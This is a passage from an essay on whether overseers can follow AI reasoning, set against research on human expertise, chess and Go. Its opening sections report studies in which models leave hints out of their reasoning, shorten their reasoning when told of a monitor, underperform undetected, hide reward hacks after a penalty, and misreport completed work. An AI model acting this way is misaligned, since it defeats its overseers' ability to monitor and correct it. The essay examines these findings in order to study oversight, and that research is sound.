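Some newer models acknowledge hints more often. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested models that anyone can download and found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hints 84.9 per cent of the time and the much smaller OLMo-3-7B-Think 56.9 per cent. Models also mentioned some hints in their reasoning but not in their answers, so a user who saw only the answer would not have known about them. The improvement since 2025 is hard to measure exactly, because these rates depend on which hints the researchers use and what they count as a mention.

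A low rate of mentioning the hint shows that the text can leave out what decided the answer. But following a hint takes hardly any calculation, so the model never needed to write about it. Korbak and colleagues point out that such tests don't separate what a model tends to write from what it has to write, and that they mostly use simple questions. A high rate shows that the model mentioned one influence the researchers already knew about, but the rest of its account could still be wrong.

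*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to a question and its reverse, with a different argument each time. For example, it might answer "yes" when asked if river A is longer than river B, and "yes" again when asked if B is longer than A. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

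An omission does not always mean that the model is hiding something. *Why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek V4 Pro, describes models that misreport the work they have done. Their reasoning often contains no plan to deceive, only something like "Let me summarize what I've done", and a false summary follows. It is unclear whether the models intend to deceive or follow some heuristic that happens to produce false reports. If it is a heuristic, there is no bad intention for an overseer to find in the text.

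### How much a monitor can infer

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI built 13 evaluations in which one model, the monitor, reads what another model wrote and tries to work out what it did. Some evaluations plant hints. Others ask the monitor to predict something about the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. A third group uses problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a mathematical problem that requires certain theorems. Human experts list those ways, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.

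This last design comes closest to testing whether the text reveals a strategy. But it works only if experts can list the strategies in advance, so it can't detect one that nobody has thought of.

The researchers score a monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of real cases and clears 90 per cent of innocent ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

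OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that, by this measure, monitors did much better with the reasoning than with actions and answers alone. They also did better when models reasoned longer. A small model that wrote a lot could be about as capable as a large one that wrote little, and easier to monitor, though it needed more computing power. This fits the argument about layers, since a larger network can do more in each pass. However, OpenAI trained each size of model only once, and one of them didn't fit the trend.

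In December 2025, OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and that two of its large training runs had done little harm to monitorability. The results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, were worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning was less useful to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the drop came from Astra writing less, and sometimes almost nothing. When the researchers compared reasoning of similar length, the gap mostly closed, though not in every case. In one set of health questions, the researchers changed the prompt in ways that shifted Astra's answers, yet its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Oddly, its final answers mentioned the influence more often than Sol's did.

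When OpenAI prevented Astra from reasoning in text, the model still completed many tasks that earlier models could not, including some that required an immediate numerical answer. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks a model can complete this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by the time a person would need. The argument that hard tasks force a model to write therefore covers less of Astra's work.

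Astra also had more control over its text. It sometimes shortened its reasoning when told about a monitor, and it could underperform undetected when testers asked it to. OpenAI found no sign that it could hide essential reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, so evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little or no writing.

These tests mostly measure what Astra can do when pushed, and a model can become harder to monitor while behaving better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But the company relies partly on reading its models' reasoning to find out how they behave. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that its ability to do this is "progressively diminishing". He gives three causes: models mix their reasoning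 with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they are becoming much more capable without written reasoning.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training pressure applied directly to a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning less informative, even if nobody intends this. In October 2026, alongside its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, Google disclosed that a penalty for reward hacking had accidentally also applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a reward by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the safety work on the new model.

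Google reports that terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the training run, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

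If the number of hacks grew by the same 26 per cent, every 100 hacks at the start, 11 silent and 89 openly mentioned, would have become 126 at the end, 46 silent and 80 openly mentioned. Openly mentioned hacks would have fallen by only about a tenth, much less than the use of hacking terms fell, so the model may also have begun to describe its shortcuts in milder language. An overseer who judged progress by the text would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

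The comparison run makes it likely that the penalty caused the change in wording. But this was one small run that wasn't used in any released model, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. The result also doesn't show that the model wanted to conceal anything, because a penalty on certain statements favours reasoning without them whether or not the model has a motive. And it doesn't show that reasoning is complete when developers don't penalise it, since about one hack in nine went unmentioned from the start.

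Developers can also miss a weakness because no test for it exists yet. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its written reasoning than any current model, but that nobody knew this when Google released it because the relevant benchmark had not been created.

### Unreadable text and reasoning without text

Reasoning can be faithful and still useless to a human reader. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes separate scores for legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Clear text that skips the decisive step would score well on legibility but badly on coverage. Neither score measures faithfulness, but both are easy to track because a general-purpose AI model assigns them.

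*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) found that many of the 14 models it studied, though not Anthropic's, lapsed into text that neither people nor AI monitors could follow, then returned to clear prose for the answer. Some of the illegible text seemed to help the models reach their answers, because accuracy fell by 53 per cent when a model had to answer using only the readable parts. But when the same model tried a question repeatedly, its less readable attempts were no more likely to be right. The text might encode a strategy that people can't read, or be largely a by-product of training.

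A model might also become able to reason without writing text. In September 2026, reports that Astra used "recurrent depth" alarmed some safety researchers (Kahn 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*). A model with recurrent depth runs the same layers several times before it writes each token. If the 80-layer network in the earlier example ran its layers ten times per token, it could take 800 steps in a row, and the 1,000-step calculation would need one written handover instead of 12.

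Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* finds this reassuring for now, because 32 layers run twice are no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was less reassured, because a developer might easily be able to increase the number of repetitions later. It isn't clear that doing so would be worthwhile. One experimental model has used 64 repetitions, but the largest published one, from July 2026, uses two.

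Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute asked specialists in circuit complexity, the mathematical study of what networks of simple operations can compute, how much a limit on depth restricts a system. Their view so far was that the limit has to be very low to make much difference. If they are right, an occasional written token is weak protection against unseen reasoning, and even ordinary networks may be deep enough to do a good deal of it.

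### Solutions trained to be checkable

Another approach is to train a model to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A strong model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in one role and incorrect solutions in the other. Training on the incorrect solutions made the verifier harder to fool.

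People with limited time, who had taken no part in the training, also became better at judging the prover's honest solutions as training went on, but worse at judging the deceptive ones. Making the solutions more readable also reduced accuracy, as the honest prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct.

Reasoning models changed how developers could use this idea, because they separate the reasoning from the answer. Rewarding the reasoning itself for being convincing would apply the kind of pressure that did harm in Google's training run. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first such model, o1-preview, from users mainly to protect it from that pressure, and has since tried not to supervise the reasoning at all. Developers can still train the final answer to be checkable, as long as overseers don't mistake it for a record of how the model got there.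 In mathematics, a checkable answer may be enough, since a computer can check a formal proof whatever strategy produced it. Checkable answers help much less in predicting how the same model will do on problems that have no such check.

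## Studies of how experts think and how novices judge them

Long before AI existed, people had to rely on reasoning they couldn't follow. A patient usually can't check a surgeon's diagnosis, and a juror can't check a chemist's evidence. If people can still tell good experts from bad ones, the same methods may also help them judge AI systems.

### What chess masters see

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters considered better moves than weaker players did, but about the same number of moves and to about the same depth. The weaker players spent much of their time on the consequences of bad moves. Masters therefore do not seem to win by calculating further ahead than other players.

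De Groot did find a difference in memory. After looking at a position for five seconds, masters could set it up again almost perfectly, and weaker players could not. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. In positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares at the first attempt, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master had no advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions.

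Chase and Simon argue that a chess master remembers a position by seeing familiar groups of pieces, which they call chunks, and not simply by having a better memory. Short-term memory has room for only about five items, but five chunks of four or five pieces each cover most of the board. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, cite an estimate that masters learn to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which let them find a good move without calculating every possibility.

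The 1973 experiment missed a small effect, which was easy to do with only one player at each level. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, found that the strongest players did better than the weakest on random boards in 12 of 13 sets of results, the exception being the 1973 experiment. An extra 400 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating of chess strength, went with about five more pieces recalled on a real board but only about one more on a random board. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found much the same in other fields, including music and computer programming. Experts remembered random material better than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. The average correlation between skill and memory was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction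 for weak results that had probably gone unpublished.

This small advantage suggests that human expertise rests partly on a very large collection of small pieces of knowledge. A player who knows tens of thousands of small patterns will find a few of them by chance on any board, even a random one. General ideas, such as "White has pressure on the light squares", should not help on a random board, because there is nothing there for them to describe. The collection of patterns is a little like the arithmetic heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3, but the comparison is limited because memory tests show what a player notices and not how he uses it to choose a move.

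### Sorting physics problems

Experts can also see a problem differently from novices. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, gave 24 textbook problems to eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. They asked both groups to sort the problems, without pencil and paper, by how they would solve them.

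Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, and each person made nearly the same piles when asked to sort again. But the two groups' piles had little in common. The undergraduates sorted by what the problems described. All eight grouped a problem about a merry-go-round with one about a rotating disc, and seven grouped two problems about blocks on a slope. The PhD students sorted by the law of physics that would solve the problem. Six of the eight paired two problems that looked quite different, because conservation of energy solves both. The PhD students also took longer, about 45 seconds per problem compared with the undergraduates' 30.

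Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems in which the same objects appeared under different laws. Two differed only in the question at the end. A student who had taken one course in mechanics sorted the problems entirely by surface features. He also put two problems under "conservation of energy" because they mentioned energy, although the researchers had designed them around conservation of momentum. A physics professor sorted all but one problem as the researchers had intended. A fourth-year undergraduate fell in between. He sorted by law but made separate piles for different objects under the same law.

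These groups were small, and later studies suggest the contrast is less sharp. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, found that surface features sometimes misled experts too, and that novices could use principles, though they mostly didn't. Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, tested whole classes of beginners, using some problems from the original study, and got different results from Chi and colleagues.

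A novice who judged the PhD students' piles by his own standards would have marked many of them wrong. But someone could have explained the principle behind the piles to him, and with a few years' study he would have sorted the problems the same way. The experts' strategy was therefore well inside the human window, even though it was unlike his own.

### What people can report about their own thinking

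An overseer may not be able to learn an expert's strategy by asking. Chase and Simon thought this was hopeless for chess perception, because it is too fast and probably inaccessible to introspection. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the much broader claim, in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. On their account, people explaining what they did mostly infer a plausible cause, as they might when explaining somebody else's behavior.

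Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which people changed without noticing. In one, people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who felt they had chosen to do so moved towards the view in the essay, but when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. In another, experimenters gave people either a good or a poor reason to accept a second series of electric shocks. Those given the poor reason had weaker physical reactions to the shocks and did better at a learning task, which suggests they had persuaded themselves that the shocks weren't so bad. Yet they didn't report significantly less pain than the others.

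Nisbett and Wilson accept that people's explanations can be right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, but an outsider could have guessed the cause in those cases too. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its addition, that it carried the one, is also what somebody would guess if they knew only that the answer was 95.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that researchers had dismissed people's reports of their own thinking too quickly. In their model, people can reliably report whatever they were attending to at the time. Reports become unreliable when people are asked about something they never attended to, such as the cause of a preference, and have to infer an answer. Thinking aloud during a task should therefore work better than explaining it afterwards. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) compared the two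 methods directly and found that thinking aloud revealed more about how people made decisions.

Ericsson and Simon also describe how to tell a good report from a bad one. A person's statement that he used subgoals to solve a problem is weak evidence, since he could easily say so without remembering anything. If he immediately names particular subgoals that are relevant to the problem and fit the other evidence about how he solved it, it is hard to see how he could do so unless he had used them. An overseer could apply the same test to a model's written reasoning.

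This defence of verbal reports is weakest for experts. Ericsson and Simon note that a process tends to become automatic when people repeat it often, which leaves them few or no intermediate steps to report. An expert who sees the answer at once may have nothing to say about a problem that a beginner, working slowly, could describe in some detail. Experts may also misjudge what beginners find hard, because they no longer notice the steps a beginner has to take.

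Other people can sometimes identify the signs an expert uses but can't describe. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Researchers then went through particular cases with them in detail and identified a range of signs, some of which had not appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which the researchers turned into a training programme for new nurses.

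The nurses' strategy was therefore hidden but still human. It took an investigation to describe, but other nurses could then learn it. Nobody could have predicted this from the nurses' silence, because they would have been just as silent if their judgments had rested on thousands of faint signs that no training programme could teach.

### Five ways to choose between experts

Most people who rely on an expert will never carry out such an investigation. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to believe that the expert has good ones. He considers a novice who must choose between two experts who disagree, without the time or ability to become an expert himself. The novice might judge them by their arguments, the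 agreement of other experts, their credentials, signs of bias, and their track records.

A novice can sometimes follow an argument and accept its conclusion for the reasons given. More often the argument includes what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth only an expert can judge. The novice can still watch two experts debate. If one answers every objection and the other has no answer to her objections, this is some sign that she knows more, even if the novice can't assess any of the answers. Speed and fluency are weaker signs, because a well-coached witness can have both without knowing the subject.

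A novice who can follow an argument can judge it just as well when a non-human strategy produced it, because its soundness depends on its steps and not on its source. Indirect signs of expertise, such as speed, fluency and having a reply to every objection, are less reliable. Language models are quick and fluent on almost every subject, including those on which they are wrong, and a system trained to win arguments may always have a reply. Experiments can test how well people judge such exchanges.

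**Agreement.** The support of many experts seems reassuring, but Goldman shows that it can be worth nothing. Suppose an expert accepts a true claim 80 per cent of the time and a false one 20 per cent of the time. His acceptance multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so a novice who started at even odds should now be 80 per cent confident. If a second expert also accepts the claim, the odds change again by the ratio

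P(second accepts | first accepts and claim is true) / P(second accepts | first accepts and claim is false).

If the second expert is equally good and judges independently, the ratio is 4 again, and the novice's confidence should rise to about 94 per cent. But if she accepts whatever the first expert accepts, both probabilities are 1 and the novice learns nothing from her agreement. The same is true if she follows him only 40 per cent of the time, unless she is more likely to follow him when he is right than when he is wrong.

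Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that this principle does not hold in general and that the formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. If a follower chose her leader carefully from among several experts, her loyalty is evidence that he is good. But ten copies of one AI model did not choose one another, so their agreement is not evidence of this kind. Copies are likely to share most of their mistakes, and models from different companies may share many if they learned from much the same text.

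However, an AI system's agreement with a person can be stronger evidence when the system uses a non-human strategy. Two doctors from the same medical school may overlook the same thing. An AI system that reaches a doctor's diagnosis by a very different method is less likely to be wrong in the same cases, so its agreement should count for more than a colleague's. An overseer would need some evidence that the system and the doctor make different mistakes, particularly since language models learn from what people write, including their mistakes.

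A novice can infer from a degree or professional licence that established experts have examined someone and found her competent. Goldman treats such credentials as another form of agreement among experts, because examiners pass candidates who share the methods and beliefs they consider fundamental to the field. A system with a non-human strategy does not share those methods, so it can earn a credential only by its answers.

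Examiners also assume a great deal about the candidate. A medical exam tests a small part of what a doctor needs to know, and it works because people who can answer its questions have usually learned the rest. An AI system might pass without having learned the rest. An examiner who tested the Llama model only in code, where it multiplied far better than in word problems, would have overestimated its general ability to multiply.

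A novice who understands nothing of an expert's work may still be able to find out who pays her, which can reveal a possible bias. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias that affects a whole field is harder to find, because the novice has no unaffected experts for comparison.

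An AI system has no salary, but overseers can ask what its training rewarded without having to follow its reasoning. If developers rewarded it for pleasing raters, overseers should expect it to favour pleasing answers. Knowing what was rewarded won't tell them about biases that nobody intended or thought to look for, such as whatever made GPT-6 Astra's answers to health questions shift when the prompt changed.

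Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence, although using it seems to require knowing which of the expert's past answers were right. He answers that a statement can be too hard for a novice to check at one time and easy to check at another. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see for themselves. Similarly, a car owner who doesn't know what is wrong with the engine can tell whether it runs after the repair. Since there are usually far more wrong answers than right ones, a person who is repeatedly right is unlikely to be guessing.

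This argument does not depend on how the expert reaches her answers, so it also applies to non-human strategies. People trust chess engines largely because of their results. But many answers never become easy to check, or do so too late to be useful. Goldman admits that novices only occasionally know the track records of the experts they are judging. He extends the method by supposing that proven experts pass on their knowledge to the people they train. It is less clear that an AI model's record carries over to its successor, because new training can change its behaviour in ways nobody intended. Test results are also weaker evidence of how a system will behave elsewhere if it can tell when it is being tested.

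The evidence that carries over best to a nonhuman expert is an argument the novice can follow or a result he can see, and with either one he is checking the answer. Indirect signs of competence depend more heavily on the expert being a person. Goldman, who considered only human experts, calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

### When intuition deserves trust

An overseer who can't check an expert's track record can still ask whether the expert had a chance to become skilled. Daniel Kahneman came to this question after spending much of his career on errors of judgment, while Gary Klein had studied experts such as fire commanders, whose quick decisions were often excellent. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

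They concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to provide reliable cues, and enough practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn those cues. Fighting fires and caring for sick babies meet these conditions fairly well, but forecasting long-term world politics does not. In a large study by Philip Tetlock, experts made such forecasts no better than people who just read newspapers. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists but emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

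An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions, because a lucky guess or a misleading rule of thumb can feel like skill. It is also not enough to know that a person is an expert in something. Auditors, for example, are good at judging hard figures such as unpaid bills, but may do much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness fractionated expertise and think it is typical of professionals.

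People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Early in the twentieth century, a physician often felt that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues to check, and they did fall ill. He was infecting them himself, because he didn't wash his hands between patients.

Both conditions can apply to an AI system, since neither depends on its strategy. A chess program learns in a perfectly regular environment and soon finds out whether it has won. A model that learns mathematics from problems with checkable answers is similar. A model that learns from human ratings also gets plenty of quick feedback, but about what raters like. When raters can't tell good work from bad, the model may be in something like the physician's position, with every success confirming a harmful habit. An overseer could therefore learn something about where to trust a model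 from how developers trained it, without looking inside the network.

It is harder to say which environments are regular enough for a machine. Kahneman and Klein point out that statistical methods can find weak regularities that people miss, and apply them more consistently. A review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, compared experts' judgments with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the two were about equal in 65, and the experts did better in 8. So a machine may succeed in a field where human experts have failed. An overseer therefore can't dismiss its answers just because no person could have found them, or use human success to judge where the machine's skill ends.

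Kahneman and Klein write that even simple rules need supervision, because changes in the world can make them obsolete. They warn that operators tend to become passive and less alert when an algorithm is in charge, as the steelworkers at Hoogovens may have done.

### Is human expertise already opaque?

A hospital manager can oversee an experienced nurse without a list of the patterns the nurse recognises, which even the nurse couldn't provide. Blood tests soon show whether the nurse was right about an infection, and other nurses can give a second opinion. Hospitals might be able to supervise an AI system in much the same way if it is just another expert whose thinking is fast and hard to describe.

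The usual reply is that human experts have the same kind of body and brain as the people who judge them, and went through training that others have gone through too. Every expert was once a novice, so there are people at every level of skill, and each can follow much of what someone at the next level does. Kahneman and Klein note that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov recognised patterns that other grandmasters couldn't see on their own, but that weaker players could see an idea was valid when someone led them through it. There may be no such range of people for a strategy that no human could carry out. Weaker AI systems could fill the gap, but the overseer would then have to trust them.

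Human experts also check their intuitions in ways that others can follow. The fire commanders whom Klein studied usually recognized a situation and thought of only one plan. They then imagined carrying it out and changed it if they saw a problem. Because this check was deliberate, a colleague could ask about it. Written reasoning might give an overseer similar access to an AI system, to the extent that the writing reflects the system's actual reasoning.

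The reply is strongest on predicting mistakes. A supervisor knows from her own experience that people get worse when they are tired, hurried or facing a new kind of case, but she has no experience of being a neural network. But the difference is one of degree, since Kahneman and Klein think that observers and the experts themselves have difficulty finding the limits of a human expert's skill. The success of human supervision is therefore good evidence that overseers can judge answers without following the strategy, provided that results come in soon. It is much weaker evidence that they could foresee the failures of a system unlike any person they have supervised. None of these studies can test that directly, because all the experts in them were human.

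Having mistakes in common with the expert also has a drawback, because the supervisor may not notice them. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* argues that experts are open to much the same biases as novices. In one of the first studies of such biases, experienced statisticians, including two who had written textbooks, chose sample sizes by intuition and chose badly, although they knew the correct rules. A simpler example is the puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but about half the students at top American universities say 10. If a student and his tutor both find 10 cents obvious, the tutor will mark it correct. A system that set up the equation every time would catch the mistake, and so might one with a stranger method, as long as that method did not also lead to 10 cents.

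## The record of chess and Go

For generations, chess masters made this kind of mistake about the endgame of king and queen against king and rook. They thought it was an easy win because the player with the queen nearly always won, but the defenders were human too and made about as many mistakes as the attackers. When strong players had the queen against Ken Thompson's tablebase in the 1970s, they could not win.

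Chess and Go provide the longest record of people judging play they don't understand. No one has been able to compete with the best chess programs for about twenty years, or with the best Go programs for about ten. Players now rely on these programs almost completely, sometimes because they understand the moves but more often because they have seen the results.

### An endgame everybody thought was easy

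At a computing conference in Toronto in 1977, Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, and Lawrence Day, a Canadian champion, tried to demonstrate the win against Thompson's table. According to Michie, whose account van Emden and Vellino quote, they failed repeatedly, to their embarrassment. Thompson could not explain to them the ideas behind the table's defence.

Thompson also challenged Walter Browne, a grandmaster who had won the US championship several times. Schaeffer, in *(Game-)tree searcher search*, dates this to 1977, though records of the games give 1978. Browne started from one of the hardest positions, 31 moves from victory with perfect play, and had 50 moves to win. After 45 moves he saw that he could not win in time, and the game was a draw. He studied the endgame, tried again from the same position turned round, and captured the rook on the 50th move.

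Browne won the rematch, but checking every move against the table shows that his grasp of the strategy had improved only slightly, if at all. In the first game he made 12 mistakes, which together set him back 23 moves, so he would have needed at least 31 + 23 = 54 moves to win. In the rematch he again made 12 mistakes, which set him back 19 moves, for a total of exactly 31 + 19 = 50. With one more mistake, he would not have won.

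The same kind of check shows why masters had thought the endgame was easy. In 24 games between strong players, the side with the queen wasted an average of 0.72 moves per turn, and the side with the rook wasted 0.83. These errors roughly cancelled out, so the side with the queen won about as quickly as it would have if both had played perfectly. Masters had plenty of practice and quick feedback, but only against opponents who shared their weaknesses.

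Friedel (2018) recalls in *How God plays chess* that top players at a tournament in New Jersey called the win "quite easy" and then repeatedly failed to achieve it. The world champions Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov also failed, in a hurried joint attempt in a press room. Peter Leko, a 14-year-old who was staying with Friedel, failed on his first attempt too. The next morning he said he had worked out the method in bed, and he won without a mistake. This is a single anecdote from Leko's host, but it suggests that a strategy existed inside Michie's human window, even though Thompson's table didn't contain it.

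People had good reason to trust the table without understanding its moves, because they could understand how Thompson had made it. As Friedel explains, the program first marks every position that is already checkmate. It then works backwards to find the positions from which a player can force one of these, and repeats this until there is nothing left to mark. Someone who understands this procedure can trust even moves that look absurd. In a drawn position, for example, the program might give up its queen for a rook because the trade leaves the game drawn.

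### From dismissal to dependence

No computer can store a table for the whole game of chess, so ordinary chess programs come without this guarantee, and strong players were slow to respect them. In 1968 the Scottish master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won. But in 1988, in Long Beach, California, the program Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, who had once been among the best players in the world. Michie (1989) discussed the defeat and a "grandmaster backlash" against computers in a lecture. He also suggested that machine strategies might not always be explainable and that grandmasters were sheltered from complexity, which fits the queen-and-rook endgame well.

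Dismissing strange computer moves was reasonable while programs were weak. They tended to grab pieces and were poor at long-term planning, so a strange move was usually bad, and a player who judged it by ordinary principles would mostly be right.

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then world champion, by 3½ to 2½. Near the end of the first game, which Kasparov won, the machine made a pointless rook move. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the statistician Nate Silver writes that Kasparov attributed the move to very deep calculation. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told Silver that a bug had made the machine choose a move at random. In the second game, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and made a quiet positional move instead. Kasparov thought this too subtle for a computer and suspected human help. He resigned that game in a position that analysts soon decided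 he could probably have drawn.

Kasparov seems to have given the machine too much credit for one move and too little for another. He understood chess better than anyone else alive, but he still couldn't tell which of the machine's surprising moves to take seriously. The result persuaded the public that computers had overtaken people, although the match had only six games.

Kasparov then tried working with computers. In 1998, in León, Spain, he and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult a program during the game. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers a month earlier. Kasparov thought the programs had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. In a 2005 online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, two American amateurs with three computers finished ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov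 credited their skill in directing the programs, such as deciding which positions to examine more deeply.

One tournament is weak evidence for a general rule, but people could clearly contribute at that time, because strong chess programs, called engines, still had weaknesses that people knew about. An engine might misjudge a slow attack or a blocked position, for example, and its human partner could overrule it. As engines improved, these opportunities became rarer, and a partner who overruled the engine was more likely to be wrong. By the late 2010s most experts thought that people added little at normal playing speeds. In correspondence chess, where players may use engines and can spend days on a move, nearly all top games now end in draws, so any remaining human contribution is hard to measure.

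Engines have since become the standard for judging human play. Broadcasts show an engine's score beside the board, so a beginner can see that a grandmaster has blundered, often before the commentators know why. Websites grade players by how much worse their moves are than the engine's choices. Investigators look for cheating by checking whether a player's moves match an engine's more often than expected for someone of that strength, so exceptionally good play can arouse suspicion.

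Players trust engine scores mainly because engines beat everyone, and because a player who doubts a score can play on against the engine and usually finds that the score was right. The player may come to understand the reason by playing on, but few people could explain why an engine prefers one quiet move to another by a fifth of a pawn.

### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Go has far more possible moves than chess, and it is much harder to tell who is ahead, so strong players rely heavily on intuition and on principles passed down for centuries.

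In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Players generally avoided this so early because it lets the opponent take a lot of territory along the edge. AlphaGo had learned from human games before it played against itself, and it estimated the chance that a person would choose the move at about 1 in 10,000.

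One of the two English-language commentators called the move very strange, and the other thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier and had since helped test it, said "It's not a human move", but soon found it beautiful. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before replying. The stone later proved useful as fighting spread across the board. AlphaGo won, and by then most experts admired the move.

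A win is weak evidence for any particular move, since this game had more than 200. In the fourth game, three days later, Lee played a surprising move in the centre, move 78, and AlphaGo began to make strange moves that turned out to be bad. Spectators could easily have been misled, because strange moves from the same program had been a sign of brilliance in the earlier game. According to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, the program's estimate of its chance of winning was still about 70 per cent just after Lee's move, and did not reflect its mistake until around move 87.

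Experts could still follow the consequences of a move once these appeared on the board, but they needed the rest of the game to do so. They also admired Lee's winning move, but stronger programs later found that AlphaGo could have countered it.

### What players learned from the programs

In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess entirely by playing against itself. It beat Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, in a match that critics considered unfair because of Stockfish's settings. DeepMind answered much of this criticism with a larger match, published in 2018, in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so it must have been much better at choosing which positions to examine.

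Many players found AlphaZero's games easier to appreciate than those of older engines. In *Game Changer* (2019), the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan describe how it often gave up pawns or pieces to make its other pieces more active, restricted the enemy king long before attacking it, and pushed a pawn at the edge of the board deep into the opponent's position. Grandmasters began to push edge pawns more readily, and Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said AlphaZero had influenced his style.

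Players adopted these habits because AlphaZero won, but the habits also made sense to them. An advanced pawn takes squares away from the king, as any club player can see. It would be wrong to conclude that AlphaZero's whole strategy is this accessible, because people can only copy what they notice and can describe. A player who pushes the pawn still has to judge whether this is the right position for it, and this judgement may be where most of AlphaZero's strength lies. (Researchers have since searched its network for ideas that players had missed.)

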